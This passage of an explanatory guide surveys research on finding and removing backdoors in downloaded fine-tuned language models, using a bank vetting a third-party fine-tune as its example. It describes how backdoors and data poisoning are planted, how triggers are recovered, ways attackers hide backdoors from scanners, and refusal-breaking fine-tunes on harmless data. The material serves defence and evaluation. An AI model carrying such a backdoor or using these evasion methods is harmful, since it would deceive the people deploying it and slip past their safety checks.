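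√(25 + 10) ≈ 5.9

The actual gap of 15 is about 2.5 standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing only the totals, as if the models had answered different prompts, gives about 2.1. Pairing the answers gives stronger evidence from the same test, and the tester only has to read the 35 changed answers instead of 1,000.

General benchmark scores are less useful. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 models and compared them with clean fine-tunes. Average scores on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 points, though scores on the one that measures truthfulness moved by up to 10 points for some backdoors. They suggest watching for such shifts, but a downloader doesn't have a matching clean fine-tune. If the downloader compares the model with its parent instead, a shift of that size could just as easily come from honest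 training.

Comparing models can also make a rare behaviour easier to notice. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers let a backdoored model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and a person skimming could easily have missed it. It stood out when the researchers scored the texts by a measure of the difference between two models. The text wouldn't have activated the backdoor, but it was on the right subject, which gives an investigator somewhere to look.

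The bank can also narrow the search by subtracting the parent's weight tables from the derivative's to see which parts of the model the fine-tuner changed. If the stranger's page describes an adapter for polite customer service, but the table that turns tokens into numbers has changed, the bank should ask why. The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger, since honest full fine-tuning changes every table.

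*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic for finding a backdoor's trigger, computed from a fine-tune's weights without running the model. The statistic ranks every token in the vocabulary. In tests on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method still worked in 10 of 12 cases where the attacker retrained the early layers on clean data to hide the backdoor. The researchers also found two ways to defeat the method and fixed only one of them.

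These results apply only to the weights that were tested, so the bank has to repeat the tests after every adapter, merge or quantisation. If it fine-tunes at 16 bits and serves the model at four, it should test the four-bit version on the serving software with the final template. Three adapters that staff can load in any combination make seven different models to test, or 14 at two precisions. The bank could test all 14, but it would be easier to allow only two or three combinations and block the rest. Storing the files' hashes with the test results lets staff check later whether the results still apply.

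### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Most backdoor detectors need something a downloader lacks, such as prompts containing the trigger, knowledge of what the attacker wants, or a clean copy of the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that needs only the model's files.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data by supplying only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then fills in a message and an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of generation settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the trigger often appears in the output. Next, the scanner searches the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This leaves a manageable list of candidates, which it places in front of ordinary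 prompts one at a time.

A trigger tends to leave three signs. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the tokens before it. The trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another, and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them. The answer also becomes very different from the answer to the same prompt without the candidate. And it becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures by entropy:

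H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor can also respond to text related in meaning to its trigger. One trained on phrases for one American politician also responded to the names of two others, in up to 97% of cases.

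*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor produced a fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13 (0.8¹³).

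### Other detection methods of 2026

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but not what triggers it. In one method, they added thousands of candidate tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour. Hasan and Hossain (2026) needed only text access in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They fed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, so that the conversation drifted towards the fine-tuning data.

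| Method | What the tester needs | Planted backdoors found | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on fixed answers | Model files | 36 of 41 models | None on 13 clean models |
| Trying candidate tokens (Hughes and colleagues) | A model to run many times, and the behaviour to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many tokens that act as general jailbreaks |
| Feeding answers back (Hasan and Hossain) | Text access, and a way to recognise a malicious answer | 5 of 6 models | 2 of 25 alarms |

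The test on candidate tokens was easier than a real one, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A real tester could try every token in a vocabulary of 32,000, but a two-token trigger would be one of about a billion possible phrases. The method also produces false leads. In one version of Qwen3-4B, trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens caused the model to label a harmful request safe, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. In another version, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues had some success in separating triggers from general jailbreaks by also measuring how sensitive the model's refusal mechanism remains when the candidate is present. They also point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. The bank could reject such a model without finding a trigger.

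Hasan and Hossain's method detected a backdoor from only 19.2% of starting prompts. On one of the six models, 20 prompts failed completely, so prompts evidently don't succeed independently at that rate. If they did, 20 of them would find a backdoor 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.808²⁰). The researchers also made detection fairly easy by training each model on 11 categories of attack and having the backdoors output an explicit malicious string. A real attacker would more likely plant one behaviour and make it look normal. Still, the method takes little effort, and the bank could use it on a hosted model, which Microsoft's scanner can't examine.

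### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a released scanner that, like Microsoft's, reconstructs triggers from text the model repeats. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models that had been poisoned to behave badly on a particular task, however the prompt was worded. But its raw output contained fragments of the biased training text for all 18, so a person who read it might have noticed the poisoning.

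*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes the same point about models trained to write insecure code in general, where a search for a trigger can't succeed because there isn't one. For the bank, the equivalent might be a model that recommends unsuitable loans or speaks badly of a competitor whenever the subject comes up, which the bank would discover only by asking about that subject.

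Triggers that depend on meaning are also hard to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out what would trigger a backdoor whose behavior they already knew. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

These gaps make a clean scan less reassuring. Suppose, as a rough example, that one in 1,000 fine-tunes of the kind the bank is considering has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 87.8% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about one in 8,200. But if half of all backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, and it catches 87.8% of the rest, the chance falls only to about one in 1,800. Nobody knows the real proportion of undetectable backdoors, and attackers can influence it, since they can run any public scanner on their own model before they upload it.

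If backdoors are rare, most alarms from a backdoor scan may be false, as with scans for malicious files. But the tester can usually find out whether a backdoor alarm is real by trying the reported trigger on fresh prompts.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the limits of its scanner. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, it may miss other types of backdoor, and Microsoft has tested it only on language models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences and not as a "silver bullet".

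### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

If the bank suspects a backdoor in the stranger's fine-tune, the safest response is to discard the model. Repair makes more sense for a model that would be expensive to replace.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes weakening an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then training the second one away. This should work if both backdoors use the same internal mechanism. To test whether they do, the researchers measured how each trigger changes the model's hidden states and compared the directions of those changes. For two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For some pairs of different types, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

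Iwahana and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the unknown backdoor's success in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with little loss of quality. The defender has to know what the attacker wanted, because the dummy backdoor must produce the same kind of behaviour. The researchers also made both backdoors themselves and trained them in similar ways, so the two may have been more alike than a real attacker's and defender's backdoors would be.

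Deleting parts of the model is a cruder way to remove backdoors. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention units from their models, the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that make answers hostile were much harder to remove. With 90% of the weights or units gone, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, and the success rate of the hostile backdoor had risen from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

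### Attacks and defences tested under the same conditions

Researchers usually test their methods on models they chose themselves, which makes results hard to compare. Li and colleagues reran a range of published attacks and defences on the same five models: Llama-3.2-1B, and the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The attacks included direct weight edits, poisoned instructions, poisoned training for agents, harmless data used to break refusals, malicious adapters, and backdoors stored in the table that turns tokens into numbers. Not every attack was run on every model.

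The weight-editing attack had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. On the three newer base models and two classification tasks, its success rates were 0%, 0%, 2%, 11%, 21% and 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper models dilute an edit made in only two layers. They may be right, but the edited models were also poor at the tasks. Llama-3.2-3B scored 50% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing, and 32% on one with four. The success rate counts only inputs that the model first classified correctly, so it is hard to judge the attack on a model that classifies poorly. Weight edits are probably less effective on newer models, but these figures don't show by how much.

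Poisoning 1% of the instruction data inserted an extra line of code into 64% to 72% of answers about programming in one language. When Li and colleagues used the same method to try to make answers about a politician negative, it made about 70% of them positive instead. They think the model they used to write the poisoned examples may be partly responsible.

Training on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs cut refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 6% in Llama's 3B instruct model, and from 100% to 22% in Qwen's. A content filter would not have flagged the file. This attack deliberately trained on the same few examples until the model overfitted, and ordinary fine-tuning needn't have the same effect. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA for one pass through 5,000 general examples, Qwen's refusals fell only from 100% to 99%, and Llama's rose from 82% to 95%. A fine-tuning service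 could therefore check for extreme overfitting as well as harmful text.

The defences were much less dependable than their original papers suggest. The next table shows three repairs applied to one kind of backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when a long literary quotation appears. Each cell gives the backdoor's success rate before and after the repair. Antidote deletes weights that seem important for harmful answers. Safe LoRA shifts an adapter's weights towards the direction of the developer's safety training.

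| Model | Training on refusals | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3B, base | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3B, instruct | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen 4B, instruct | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

No repair worked on every model, and two made the Llama 3B base model comply with more harmful requests even without the trigger. Its compliance rate rose from 10% to 100% after training on refusals, and from 4% to 88% after Antidote. Li and colleagues counted any answer without refusal words as compliance, so some of those answers may have been useless, but the model had clearly stopped refusing most of the requests.

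The starting figures also vary widely for what should be the same attack. Qwen's instruct model began at 56% in one experiment and 4% in another. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so changes of a few points mean little. But the small sample can't explain a gap this large, so the planted backdoors must have differed from run to run.

Detection transferred just as badly. BEAT, which detects inputs that disturb the model's refusals, had caught nearly all triggered inputs in its original tests on a different backdoor. When Li and colleagues used it on models whose backdoor changed a classification label, it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate, because that backdoor doesn't affect refusals. Safe LoRA failed for a similar reason against malicious adapters that didn't change the attention layers, lowering their success rate by no more than about four points.

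All five models are small, and the results may differ for larger ones. For the bank, this means that a defence's published success rate applies to the kinds of backdoor and model its makers tested. After any repair, the bank has to rerun the full set of tests, including harmful requests with no trigger.
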